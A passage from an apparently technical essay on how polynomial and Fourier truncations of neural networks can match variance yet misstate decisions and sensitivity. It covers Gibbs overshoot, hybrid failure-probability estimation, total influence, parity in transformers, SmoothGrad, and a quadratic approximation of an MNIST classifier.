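It is negative up to $Z=0.409$, positive from there to 0.873, and negative again up to 1.

| Degree | R² | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 77.4% |

The expansion converges in mean square, so R² tends to 100% as the degree grows. It reaches 99% at degree 63. Li and Xiu report an estimated failure probability of about 3/4 for any finite degree.

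The cause is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of finitely many smooth terms cannot jump, so it rises steeply, overshoots, and then oscillates around the correct level. *Gibbs Phenomenon and Friedel Oscilations* (2026) gives the limiting size of the first overshoot for trigonometric series as about 8.95% of the jump. For the sign function, which jumps from $-1$ to $+1$, the first peak therefore tends to 1.179 instead of 1. Antu and Cullinan (2022), in *Towards a Universal Gibbs Constant*, recount Kaber's proof that Legendre truncations have the same limit, and they prove the same for Hermite truncations. In Li and Xiu's example the jump has size 1, so the first peak tends to about 0.09 above zero.

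The smaller ripples farther from the jump spoil the estimate, because they keep crossing zero even as they become shallower. The persistent peak matters less as the degree rises, since it moves towards the jump and affects fewer inputs. Antu and Cullinan explain that the turning points of a Legendre truncation are the nonzero roots of another orthogonal polynomial, so a truncation of degree $2n+1$ has $n$ of them on each side of the jump. At degree 63 there are 31 turning points between 0 and 1. The ripples are below zero on about half of that interval, which wrongly adds about a quarter of all inputs to the half that really fail.

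If the threshold were $-0.5$, halfway up the jump, the truncations of degree 1, 3 and 5 would make no errors. The errors therefore come from placing the threshold level with a flat stretch of the output. The jump alone does not cause them, as we already saw with the majority function.

### A single ReLU unit

Neural networks produce flat stretches routinely, because a ReLU returns exactly 0 for every negative input. Take one ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input $z$, and ask whether its output is above zero. The answer is yes exactly when $z>0$. Using the coefficients from the first section, the quadratic truncation is

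$$p(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}+\frac z2+\frac{z^2-1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.199+0.5\,z+0.199\,z^2 .$$

The variance of the ReLU is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$, and the terms of degree 1 and 2 hold 0.330 of it, so R² is 96.7%.

Setting $p$ to zero and dividing by its leading coefficient gives $z^2+\sqrt{2\pi}\,z+1=0$, with roots at about $-0.50$ and $-2.01$. The truncation is positive above $-0.50$ and below $-2.01$, whereas the ReLU is positive only above 0. They therefore disagree between $-0.50$ and 0, which contains 19.1% of inputs, and below $-2.01$, which contains another 2.2%. The truncation gives the wrong answer on 21.3% of inputs.

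Adding more terms does not help. The next nonzero coefficients are $-1/\sqrt{48\pi}\approx-0.081$ at degree 4 and $1/\sqrt{160\pi}\approx0.045$ at degree 6. The table also shows the results when the threshold is 0.3 for both the output and the truncation.

| Highest degree kept | R² | Flip rate, threshold 0 | Flip rate, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 21.3% | 4.7% |
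| 4 | 98.6% | 20.9% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 21.5% | 0.4% |

As the fit improves, the flip rate falls when the threshold is 0.3 but hardly changes when the threshold is 0, because the truncation oscillates around zero over the whole negative half of the inputs. The general flip-rate bound from the last section also never drops below 50% when the threshold is 0, because half of the inputs then have a margin of exactly zero.

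One cheap repair, as with the AND function, is to move the truncation's threshold. Since

$$p(z)-0.199\approx z\,(0.5+0.199\,z),$$

comparing $p$ with 0.199 instead of 0 gives the right answer for every $z$ above $-2.51$. The flip rate falls from 21.3% to 0.6%. So the quadratic did contain nearly all the information needed for the decision, and only its threshold was in the wrong place. Finding a good shift requires the network's decisions on a sample of inputs, and a shift can only work if the truncation's values on the flat stretch are mostly separate from its values elsewhere.

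*Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the flip rate falls to zero as the fit improves. It assumes that the approximation is within some distance $e$ of the model at every input, and that any interval of width $w$ contains at most a share $Lw$ of the model's outputs. The second assumption implies the margin condition with $\alpha=1$, and the flip rate is then at most $2Le$. A ReLU fails the second assumption because half of its outputs are exactly zero. The quadratic truncation fails the first because its distance from the ReLU grows without limit as $z$ becomes very negative. For unbounded inputs, Wagner and colleagues suggest restricting the analysis to a large bounded region and adding the probability that an input falls outside it to the error.

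### Querying the original near the threshold

Li and Xiu's own repair keeps the threshold where it is and stops relying on the surrogate close to it:

1. Build a surrogate $g_N$ whose average error is known.
2. Choose a cut-off $c>0$.
3. Draw random inputs from the input distribution.
4. Evaluate the surrogate on each input. If $|g_N|>c$, accept its sign as the decision.
5. If $|g_N|\le c$, run the original model and use its decision instead.
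6. Estimate the failure probability as the share of inputs with a negative decision.

Their theorem gives a safe value for $c$. For any $p\ge1$, define the error norm as $E_p=(\mathbb{E}|g-g_N|^p)^{1/p}$, which for $p=2$ is the root mean square error. If the tolerance is $\varepsilon$ and

$$c>\frac{E_p}{\varepsilon^{1/p}},$$

then the estimated failure probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

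The proof is similar to that of the general flip-rate bound. A decision can be wrong only where the surrogate's value is more than $c$ from zero and the original value is zero or has the opposite sign, so the error there exceeds $c$. The share of inputs with an error that large is at most $(E_p/c)^p$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. This argument also limits the number of individual flips. That is stronger than the theorem, since flips in opposite directions can cancel and leave the failure probability correct even when individual decisions are wrong.

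The guarantee can require sending most inputs back to the original network. Suppose the surrogate's output is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its root mean square error is 0.1, and we tolerate 1% of wrong decisions. Then $c=0.1/\sqrt{0.01}=1$, and the 68% of inputs whose surrogate output is within $c$ of zero go back to the original. If no inputs were sent back, the flip rate under the Gaussian estimate would be only about 3.2%.

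How far we can reduce that figure depends on what we know about the residual. If we know only its root mean square, we can hardly reduce it at all. With a cut-off of about 0.99, a residual can use up the whole error budget by pushing the surrogate's output just past zero on the 1% of inputs just outside the cut-off. But most residuals are not arranged like this. The table shows how the figure falls if the residual is Gaussian with the same root mean square and we use progressively more of that information.

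| Information used | Cut-off $c$ | Share sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error, $p=2$ | 1.00 | 68% |
| Fourth moment, $p=4$ | 0.42 | 32% |
| Gaussian probability of a residual above $c$ | 0.26 | 20% |
| Gaussian residual independent of the surrogate, counting only flips | 0.08 | 6% |

A residual larger than $c$ changes the decision only if it has the opposite sign to the surrogate's output and exceeds it in magnitude. This condition, which is not used in the theorem, accounts for the largest saving in the final row and makes more than nine tenths of the queries unnecessary in the Gaussian case. Li and Xiu describe the formula as an upper bound and expect fewer queries in practice.

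Li and Xiu also propose an iterative version that needs no cut-off. It sorts the inputs by $|g_N|$, runs the original on the 100 with the smallest values, then on the next 100, and stops when a batch leaves the estimated failure probability unchanged. They tested it on a simple differential equation with a random rate, using a million inputs and a true failure probability of about 0.35%. With the degree-11 surrogate, the procedure needed 300 runs of the original and matched the full simulation exactly. With the degree-5 surrogate, it stopped after 1,000 runs with an error of 0.25 percentage points, about 70% of the true probability. The procedure can stop too early because a batch with no net change does not rule out flips farther from zero.

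*Determination of Bond Wire Failure Probabilities in Microelectronic Packages* (2016) applies the hybrid rule to the thin wires inside chip packages, and *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach* (2023) uses a neural network as the surrogate. In *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) explain why the cut-off is hard to choose. If it is too large, more slow runs of the original model are needed, and if it is too small, the surrogate misplaces part of the boundary and biases the estimate. Their method fits additional polynomials near the threshold, so that most inputs there no longer need a run of the original.

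A flat stretch at the threshold is a problem for both approaches. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs has an output of exactly zero. On those inputs the surrogate's value is all error, and the error exceeds Li and Xiu's cut-off $c$ on less than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. At least $q-\varepsilon$ of all inputs must therefore be re-evaluated with the original model, however accurate the surrogate is. Li and Xiu expect to re-evaluate only a small portion, in proportion to the failure probability, but in their own step example it would be about half. A locally fitted polynomial gets the zero-output inputs right only if it equals zero exactly or at least stays on the correct side of it.

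The ReLU unit has the same floor. Its quadratic truncation has a root mean square error of 0.106, so the theorem gives $c = 1.06$ for a 1% tolerance, which sends back 88% of inputs. A cut-off of 0.2 would reduce the flip rate to 0.6% but still send back 49% of inputs, nearly all of the flat half.

Running a small network again takes little compute, but its answer does not explain anything. When the surrogate serves as an explanation, step 5 therefore amounts to abstaining, and the share of inputs outside the cut-off is the share of decisions that the truncation accounts for. In the Gaussian example with $c=1$, this coverage is 32%. It should be reported alongside the explanation's flip rate, because abstaining on every input would give a flip rate of zero. Polynomials that bound the network from above and below could also mark the inputs on which to abstain.

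### Whether classifiers are flat at their threshold

Li and Xiu, and Wagner and colleagues, study engineering models, so their results don't show how often a trained classifier has this problem. Exact ties are probably uncommon, because a typical classifier's logit difference is a weighted sum of many hidden units plus a constant. If every hidden ReLU is off over some region, the output there equals the constant, which would be zero only by coincidence or by design. When the constant is not zero, the flat stretch lies some distance from the threshold, as in the right-hand column of the ReLU table, and a better fit reduces the flip rate.

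Some questions put the threshold on a flat stretch, such as whether a hidden ReLU unit is active, or whether a model whose last step replaces negative predictions with 0 predicts any amount of a quantity. Rounding the logits to low precision can also create exact ties. In all these cases the answer depends on how one counts a zero. Li and Xiu count it as safe, while Gaymann and colleagues count it as a failure. This difference changes the true failure probability of the function $g=0$ from 0 to 1.

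Outputs can also be almost flat near a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives half of its inputs a probability near 0 and the other half a probability near 0.995, and a user acts only when the probability exceeds 0.99. An expansion of the probability with a root mean square error of 0.01 has an R² of about 99.96%, but that error is twice the gap of 0.005 between the upper group and the threshold. The logit difference is about 5.29 for the upper group and 4.60 at the threshold, a gap of about 0.7, so expanding the logit difference instead may leave more room for error.

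To check for the problem before relying on R², one can compute the share of inputs on which the network's output lies within one root mean square error of the threshold. For the ReLU unit and its quadratic truncation, this share is 54% with the threshold at 0 and 8% with the threshold at 0.3.

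## High-degree terms that carry little energy and much of the sensitivity

A truncation can closely match a network's output, and even all of its decisions, yet misrepresent how the output changes when one input changes. Flipping an input reverses the sign of every parity that contains it. A term with one input therefore changes sign under only one possible flip, while a term with 100 inputs changes sign under any of 100, but the energy of each depends only on its squared coefficient. A function's large coefficients may therefore largely determine the size of its output but be a very poor guide to its response to changes, although Reing and colleagues repeat the common view that they largely determine its behaviour.

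### Total influence

Write $x^{\oplus i}$ for the input $x$ with its $i$-th entry flipped. Terms without $x_i$ stay the same and terms with $x_i$ change sign, so

$$f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i}) = 2\sum_{S\ni i} c_S\,\chi_S(x).$$

Halving this difference, squaring it and averaging gives the influence of input $i$, and by Parseval's identity it equals the sum of $c_S^2$ over all terms that contain $x_i$. Adding up the influences of all inputs counts each term once for every input in it. The result is the total influence,

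$$I[f]=\sum_S |S|\,c_S^2 .$$

For a function with values $\pm1$, the total influence is the average number of inputs whose flip would change the output. The majority of three bits has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3, each with energy 1/4, so its total influence is $3/4+3/4=1.5$. Counting flips directly gives the same value. No single flip changes the result on the two unanimous inputs, and two of the three flips change it on each of the other six, so the average is $12/8=1.5$. The degree-1 truncation keeps 75% of the energy but only half of the total influence.

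The share of total influence that a truncation misses measures its error in predicting how the network's output changes when one input entry is flipped. If we flip a random entry of a random input, this share equals the mean squared difference between the change in the network's output and the change in the truncation's, divided by the mean square of the network's change.

### A spectrum with 99% of the energy at degree 1

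Take 100 fair $\pm1$ inputs and

$$f(x)=a\,(x_1+\dots+x_{100})+0.1\,x_1x_2\cdots x_{100},\qquad a=\frac{\sqrt{0.99}}{10}\approx0.0995 .$$

The linear terms together hold 99% of the energy and the degree-100 parity holds 1%. The total influence is $0.99\times1+0.01\times100=1.99$, of which the parity supplies 1.00, or about half.

When one input flips, the linear part changes by 0.199 and the parity term by 0.200. In half of all cases they change in the same direction, and the output changes by 0.399. In the other half they nearly cancel, and the output changes by 0.001. The truncation always changes by 0.199, so its response is never close to the network's, despite an R² of 99%.

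Its decisions are still all correct if the threshold is 0 and an output of zero counts as $+1$. The parity term is too small to change the sign of the output unless the inputs sum to zero. In that case exactly 50 of them are $-1$, so the parity is $+1$ and both decisions are $+1$.

Butler and colleagues point out that many importance scores, including influence, can be computed directly from a surrogate's coefficients. Here the truncation would assign each input an influence of 0.0099, when the true value is 0.0199. A method that keeps the largest coefficients instead of those of lowest degree would avoid this error, because the parity's coefficient of 0.1 is slightly larger than any other. But it would first have to find the parity among $2^{100}$ possible terms.

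### Noise on all inputs at once

Real disturbances often affect several inputs together. Suppose each input flips independently with probability $p$, which turns $x$ into $y$. The average of $x_iy_i$ is then $\rho=1-2p$, and the average of $\chi_S(x)\chi_S(y)$ is $\rho^{|S|}$, because the inputs are independent. All cross terms vanish, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)]=\sum_S\rho^{|S|}c_S^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(f(x)-f(y))^2]=2\sum_S\big(1-\rho^{|S|}\big)c_S^2 .$$

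The first quantity is the noise stability. The second is the mean squared change, which is approximately $4p\,I[f]$ for very small $p$. At larger $p$, the high-degree terms saturate. For the 99-to-1 spectrum, $p=1\%$ gives $\rho=0.98$ and $\rho^{100}\approx0.133$. Leaving out the common factor of 2, the linear terms contribute $0.99\times0.02=0.0198$ and the parity contributes $0.01\times0.867=0.0087$, which is 30% of the total.

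| Probability that each input flips | Parity's share of the mean squared change |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 48% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% |

At 50% the new input is unrelated to the old one, and the shares equal the energy shares again. R² therefore describes how well a truncation predicts the difference in output between two unrelated inputs, while total influence does this for two neighbouring inputs.

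One can also use noise stability to limit the energy at high degree without computing any coefficients. If noise reduces $\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)]$ to $1-\delta$ times the energy, the terms of degree $T$ or more hold at most $\delta/(1-\rho^T)$ of the energy. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* applies bounds of this kind to language models with 256 input tokens. If its published figures are read as fractions, which is the cautious reading, the share of energy at degree 15 and above is at most 0.0005 for GPT-2, 0.016 for Gemma, and 0.02 for BERT and RoBERTa. The limits from total influence are looser, up to 0.19 for RoBERTa. These are all upper limits, not measured coefficients, and a limit of 2% would still allow the 1% of energy that supplies half of the total influence in the example above.

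The same paper measures how influence is divided among tokens, using the mean absolute gradient instead of squared changes. Between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens had the most, but every token had some. An explanation that includes only the most influential tokens therefore leaves out many small effects.

### The mean squared gradient

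For continuous inputs, small changes take the place of flips, and the gradient measures the response. The derivative of a Hermite polynomial is a multiple of the previous one, $h_k'=\sqrt{k}\,h_{k-1}$. For example, the derivative of $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ is $\sqrt2\,z$. Differentiating a function term by term therefore multiplies the energy at degree $k$ by $k$. With several independent Gaussian inputs, adding up the squared partial derivatives gives

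$$\mathbb{E}\,|\nabla f|^2=\sum_\alpha|\alpha|\,c_\alpha^2 ,$$

where $|\alpha|$ is the degree of the term. This is the Gaussian counterpart of total influence, and a spectrum with 99% of the energy at degree 1 and 1% at degree 100 again gives 1.99.

The ReLU shows how far energy and sensitivity can differ for an ordinary network component. Its slope is 0 for half of all inputs and 1 for the other half, so its mean squared slope is 1/2.

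| Highest degree kept | R² | Share of the mean squared slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 87.1% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 89.5% |

The ReLU's slope is a step function, and polynomials converge slowly to a step as their degree rises, as the last section showed. R² passes 99% at degree 6, but capturing 99% of the mean squared slope takes a degree of roughly 650. At $z=-2$, where the ReLU is flat, the quadratic truncation has a slope of about $-0.3$.

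### An error that includes the gradient

A Sobolev error adds the error in the gradient to the error in the output. With a weight $\lambda\ge0$ it is

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,|\nabla f-\nabla g|^2 ,$$

and for a truncation it equals the sum of $(1+\lambda|\alpha|)\,c_\alpha^2$ over the dropped terms. With $\pm1$ inputs, half the change caused by each flip replaces the partial derivative. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much an error in the response counts relative to an error in the value. At $\lambda=1$ the degree-1 truncation of the 99-to-1 spectrum misses $1.01/2.99$, or 34%, of the corresponding total. With $\lambda=0$ it misses 1%.

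The best weights for a given set of terms are still the original coefficients, because each term also contributes separately to the new error. Only the ranking of the terms changes, so the best $k$ terms to keep are now those with the largest values of $(1+\lambda|\alpha|)\,c_\alpha^2$. For masked words, one can estimate the error without knowing the coefficients by hiding or restoring one random word at a time and recording how much the outputs of the network and the surrogate each change.

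A Sobolev error detects a surrogate that has nearly the right value everywhere but responds wrongly to small changes. It can also be large when all the surrogate's decisions are correct. The majority of 101 votes has a total influence of about 8.0. Its degree-1 truncation accounts for only 0.64 (8%) of that, although the truncation always has the right sign. Flipping one vote changes the majority only if the other 100 are tied, but it always changes the truncation by the same small amount. This error matters for predicting how much a particular vote would change the output, but not for predicting the result of the vote.

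### Tasks that need high-degree terms

The parity function is a single term of the highest possible degree, and it appears in some practical tasks. A parity bit, the simplest checksum, is the parity of all the data bits, and each bit of a cyclic redundancy check is the parity of some subset of them. Stacked negations also compute a parity. If each of $k$ places in a sentence may or may not contain a "not", and each "not" reverses the meaning, then the truth value is a product of $k$ signs. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a different case, a path-finding task whose answer changes completely with a single token of the query. That token has a large influence, but the total influence of all the tokens can still be modest.

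If the decision itself has a high total influence, low-degree surrogates must also get decisions wrong. Let $f$ and $g$ be $\pm1$ functions of $n$ inputs that disagree on a share $\delta$ of them. Whenever flipping an input changes $f$ but not $g$, the two must disagree either before or after the flip, which happens with probability at most $2\delta$. Summing over the $n$ inputs gives

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{I[f]-I[g]}{2n}.$$

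A linear threshold rule on 100 inputs has a total influence of at most about 8, which majority attains. The bound therefore implies that the rule disagrees with parity on at least 46% of input strings, close to the earlier limit from the rule's coefficients. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) uses a theorem of Kane that extends the limit on total influence to the signs of polynomials of any fixed degree. That limit grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt n$, so for large $n$ the sign of such a polynomial can match parity on little more than half of input strings.

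### Whether transformers learn sensitive functions

Transformers can represent parity but have difficulty learning it on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to how the architecture combines inputs. Attention averages over positions, so with moderate weights, changing one of $n$ inputs moves the final output by only about $1/n$. Layer normalisation can amplify that change because it divides the activations at a position by their standard deviation, which can be tiny. Either the amplification or the weights must grow with input length for parity, but their bound requires no such growth on average for majority, whose total influence is only about $0.8\sqrt n$.

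Large amplification makes the solution fragile because a small change to the parameters also changes the tiny standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin prove that for a transformer with $\pm1$ outputs, arbitrarily small random changes to the parameters produce a mean squared change in the output of at least about $I[f]/n$ on long inputs. This lower bound is close to 1 for parity and close to 0 for majority.

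They tested the prediction on transformers trained to compute parity, majority, the first bit and the mean, at input lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each. They discarded runs whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001, then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to the parameters and measured how much the output changed. For parity, the change grew steadily with input length. For the other three functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew.

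In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random functions of ten bits, and let them label the rest. The completed functions had lower total influence than the originals, and the gap was wider with smaller training sets. Total influence is the average degree weighted by energy, so this drop is evidence that transformers are biased towards low-degree functions when they fill in missing data. New transformers trained on all 1,024 inputs were less fragile when they fitted the completed functions than when they fitted the originals. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on the related idea that functions of higher degree require larger weights and a more sharply curved loss.

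*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) studies the whole distribution of sensitivities instead of the average. It proves that, with probability 1, a transformer with random parameters has many inputs on which no single bit flip changes the decision, once the input length $N$ is large enough. With width $D$ and $L$ layers, there are at least $N^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$ such inputs. Parity has none, so random parameters almost never compute it at long lengths. A random Boolean function has at least one such input with a probability of only about 63%, so the result reflects the architecture and not just a shortage of sensitive functions.

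However, the theorem does not depend on a function's degree. It also rules out the degree-1 function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. In experiments, Kövér and colleagues found that transformers do learn this function and majority at moderate lengths, while those trained on parity failed to reach the right distribution of sensitivities. The length that counts as "long enough" can also be very large. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives about $N^{59}$ inputs, which exceeds the $2^N$ possible inputs until $N$ passes roughly 535.

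These results make it plausible that low-degree terms hold most of a trained transformer's energy, but they don't show that the other terms are negligible. In some of Hahn and Rofin's training runs, including 39 at length 25, the model did learn parity. Their theory covers encoders with a single output and concerns the shape of the loss, not the course of training.

Sensitive functions also become easy if the model writes down intermediate results. To compute a parity step by step, a model can multiply each input by the previous result, $t_i=x_i\,t_{i-1}$. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found little fragility even at lengths around 300. Each step is a single term of degree 2, so a quadratic approximation captures it exactly. Truncating the full parity of $n$ inputs below degree $n$ leaves only zero. A low-degree explanation of a model that reasons in steps should therefore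 cover one step at a time.

### What smoothing removes from gradient explanations

A common way to explain an image classifier is to colour each pixel by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. For ReLU networks these maps look grainy. SmoothGrad, a popular remedy, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Since averaging and differentiation can trade places,

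$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f(x+\varepsilon)],$$

the smoothed map is the exact gradient of a different function, the network averaged over noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaging multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. It leaves slow variation almost untouched and removes the high-frequency tail.

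Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define the cost as an explanation gap, the squared difference between the network's gradient and the surrogate's, added up over inputs. In terms of frequencies it is proportional to

$$\int\omega^2\,|\hat f(\omega)-\hat g(\omega)|^2\,d\omega ,$$

where $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ are the Fourier transforms of the network and the surrogate. This is the gradient part of a Sobolev error. The factor $\omega^2$ corresponds to the degree in the Hermite basis, where a wave of frequency $\omega$ has an average degree of $\omega^2$.

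The surrogate behind an explanation method is usually not available as a function, so as a proxy they compute the average spatial frequency of each map and record how much it differs from that of the plain gradient. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000, for a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. The right-hand columns are for the same architecture trained with a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU.

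| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: shift | Smooth: frequency | Smooth: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowers the average frequency by 27%. Training with the smooth activation lowers it by 48%, and the map is still the gradient of the network in use, so there is no gap. However, this requires retraining, which produces a different network. In pretrained ImageNet models, SmoothGrad shifts the frequency much less, by 0.017 in a ResNet-50 and 0.001 in a vision transformer. GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer, shifts it most in both models, by 0.130 and 0.041.

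A large shift in average frequency shows that a method has changed the map. Two unrelated maps can have the same average frequency, however, so a small shift does not show that the map is faithful, and the 0.007 for integrated gradients is weak evidence that its map resembles the plain gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues also rely on a theorem, which assumes strongly correlated pixels, to link spatial frequency in the map to sharp changes in the network.

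Smoothing is risky because it can produce the same explanation for networks that behave differently. Two networks that differ only in a small, rapidly varying term have nearly identical smoothed maps, even though a tiny change to the image changes the output of one of them.

### When deployed inputs are noisy

There is a reasonable defence of truncation. If the inputs are noisy in use, a term that depends on 100 of them is unreliable anyway, and averaging over the noise nearly eliminates it. The average output for a clean input $x$ is

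$$\mathbb{E}[f(y)\mid x]=\sum_S\rho^{|S|}c_S\,\chi_S(x).$$

With a flip probability of 1%, the parity's coefficient in the 99-to-1 spectrum falls from 0.1 to 0.013, while the linear coefficients lose only 2%. The linear terms then account for 99.98% of the averaged function's energy and 98% of its total influence.

But this defence applies only to a user who repeats a noisy measurement and averages the results, or who cares only about the average outcome. A network that receives one noisy input returns $f(y)$, and $y$ is uniformly distributed, just as $x$ was, so the truncation's error on that output is still 1% of the energy. The truncation also still misses 30% of the mean squared change that the noise causes.

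It also applies to predicting a clean label from noisy inputs. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, note that the best predictor is the sign of the noise-averaged function. For a random Boolean function of many inputs, their formula gives this predictor a total influence of about $0.43n$ at 10% noise and $0.30n$ at 25%, compared with $0.5n$ for the function itself. In 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to eight inputs, the best predictor was never more sensitive than the original function.

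Parity is an exception, because averaging multiplies it by the positive number $\rho^k$, which doesn't change its sign. The parity of the noisy inputs is still the best guess, but its accuracy is only $(1+\rho^k)/2$, which is 70% for four inputs at 10% noise and 57% for 100 inputs at 1% noise. In the second case, replacing the parity with a coin toss lowers accuracy by at most seven percentage points.

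A function that fits noisy data well can still be wrong on clean inputs. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on noisy versions of their random functions. The networks reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy validation data, but tests on clean inputs showed that they usually failed to learn the original function. In a controlled case where two functions were almost equally accurate on the noisy data, the transformers learned the less sensitive one. They learned the more sensitive target only when an extra term in the training loss rewarded sensitivity, and only for a narrow range of that term's weight. The experiments used independent flips, often at high rates, so the results may not carry over to the noise in ordinary text. But a truncation checked only on noise-averaged outputs carries the same risk, because the terms it omits have their full effect on a clean input.

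## Polynomial and Fourier truncations tested on small trained networks

On a trained network, one can measure both how much variance an approximation explains and how it changes the network's decisions. Researchers have done at least part of this for two kinds of small network, one that classifies handwritten digits and one that adds numbers.

### A quadratic approximation of a digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg's digit classifier has one hidden layer of ReLU units and returns ten logits for each 28 × 28-pixel image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They approximate the logits with the linear and quadratic functions of the 784 pixel values that minimise squared error.

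The linear fit has a closed form if the inputs $x$ are Gaussian. Write one logit as

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i),\qquad y_i=w_i\cdot x+b_i .$$

The slopes of the best linear fit are $\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,f)$, as in any regression. Each $y_i$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, so it is Gaussian too, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i),x_j)=p_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,x_j),$$

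where $p_i$ is the average slope of the ReLU, or simply the probability that the unit is active. Putting this into the regression formula cancels the covariance of the inputs, and the slopes become $\sum_i v_i\,p_i\,w_i$. The best linear fit therefore replaces each ReLU with a straight line of slope $p_i$. A unit that is active half the time gets slope 1/2, which is the ReLU's degree-1 Hermite coefficient, and a unit whose average input is one standard deviation above zero gets 0.84. The derivation allows the pixels to be correlated.

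The quadratic fit adds all squares and products of pixels, of which there are $784\times785/2=307{,}720$. Belrose and Rigg reduce the averages it requires to integrals over one variable by splitting each pixel value into a part that depends linearly on $y_i$ and an independent remainder. But the regression also needs the covariance matrix of these quadratic terms, which has about 95 billion entries. If the pixels were independent standard Gaussians, the matrix would be diagonal and the problem easy. They therefore solve that version first, then adjust the coefficients by gradient descent on samples from a more realistic mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit, with the means and covariances of the real images. The error has no suboptimal local minima, so the result should be close to the true optimum.

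The quadratic explains over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on samples from the mixture, even at the end of training. Samples from such a mixture are hard for people to distinguish from real digits, but the 95% figure applies to the mixture, not to MNIST itself.

### Three checks on the approximation

Belrose and Rigg first tracked the share of variance that linear and quadratic fits left unexplained during training. The share rises sharply for the linear fit between steps 500 and 1,000 and keeps rising until about step 4,000, while it stays nearly constant for the quadratic fit. They conclude that the network learns roughly linear features first and largely quadratic ones later.

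For the second check, Belrose and Rigg measured the KL divergence between the network's class probabilities and those of each approximation. The KL divergence follows the same pattern as the unexplained variance, except in the first few hundred steps, when the unexplained variance falls for both approximations and the KL divergence does not. They suggest that training may remove random noise from the network at this stage, making it simpler for a while.

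A simpler explanation may be that the network's outputs grew, as they usually do early in training. Unexplained variance is a ratio, whereas KL divergence depends on the absolute size of the errors in the logits. If the variance of the outputs rises from 1 to 10 while the unexplained share falls from 4% to 2%, the mean squared error still rises from 0.04 to 0.2. The approximation then explains a larger share of the variance but gives less accurate probabilities. Belrose and Rigg don't report the size of the outputs, so this explanation is a guess.

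The third check uses real test images. The linear fit has ten outputs, so it responds to at most ten directions in the 784-dimensional image space. A singular value decomposition ranks these directions by how strongly the outputs respond to them. Belrose and Rigg removed the top directions from every test image and measured the accuracy of the network and both approximations.

All three accuracies fell together. The network's accuracy was below 50% after four directions were removed and close to chance after all ten were, although people can still read the digits in the altered images. With all ten removed, the linear fit must fail because it returns the same ten logits for every image. The ReLU network does not have to fail, so its drop in accuracy is good evidence that it relies on the directions the linear fit identifies. A control, such as removing the ten directions along which the images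 vary most, would strengthen this evidence, but Belrose and Rigg report none.

None of the three checks compares decisions image by image, so Belrose and Rigg give no rate of agreement between the network and either approximation. That rate can't be inferred from the 95% or from the matching accuracies. In the two-class Gaussian case, an R² of 95% corresponds to about 7% of decisions changed, but with ten classes and unknown margins, the share could be well above or below that.

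### Equal accuracy does not mean equal decisions

Suppose a network classifies the first five of ten images correctly and its approximation classifies the other five correctly. Both have an accuracy of 50%, and they disagree on every image. In general, if two classifiers have accuracies $a$ and $b$ on a task with many classes, then

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{agreement}\ \le\ 1-|a-b| .$$

Both must be correct on at least a share $a+b-1$ of inputs, which gives the lower limit, and they disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, which gives the upper limit.

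Two models that are each 98% accurate must agree on at least 96% of the images, but if each is 50% accurate, their agreement can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Matching accuracies are therefore the weakest evidence of matching decisions where the third check looks most impressive, after four directions are removed and the network is wrong on more than half of the images.

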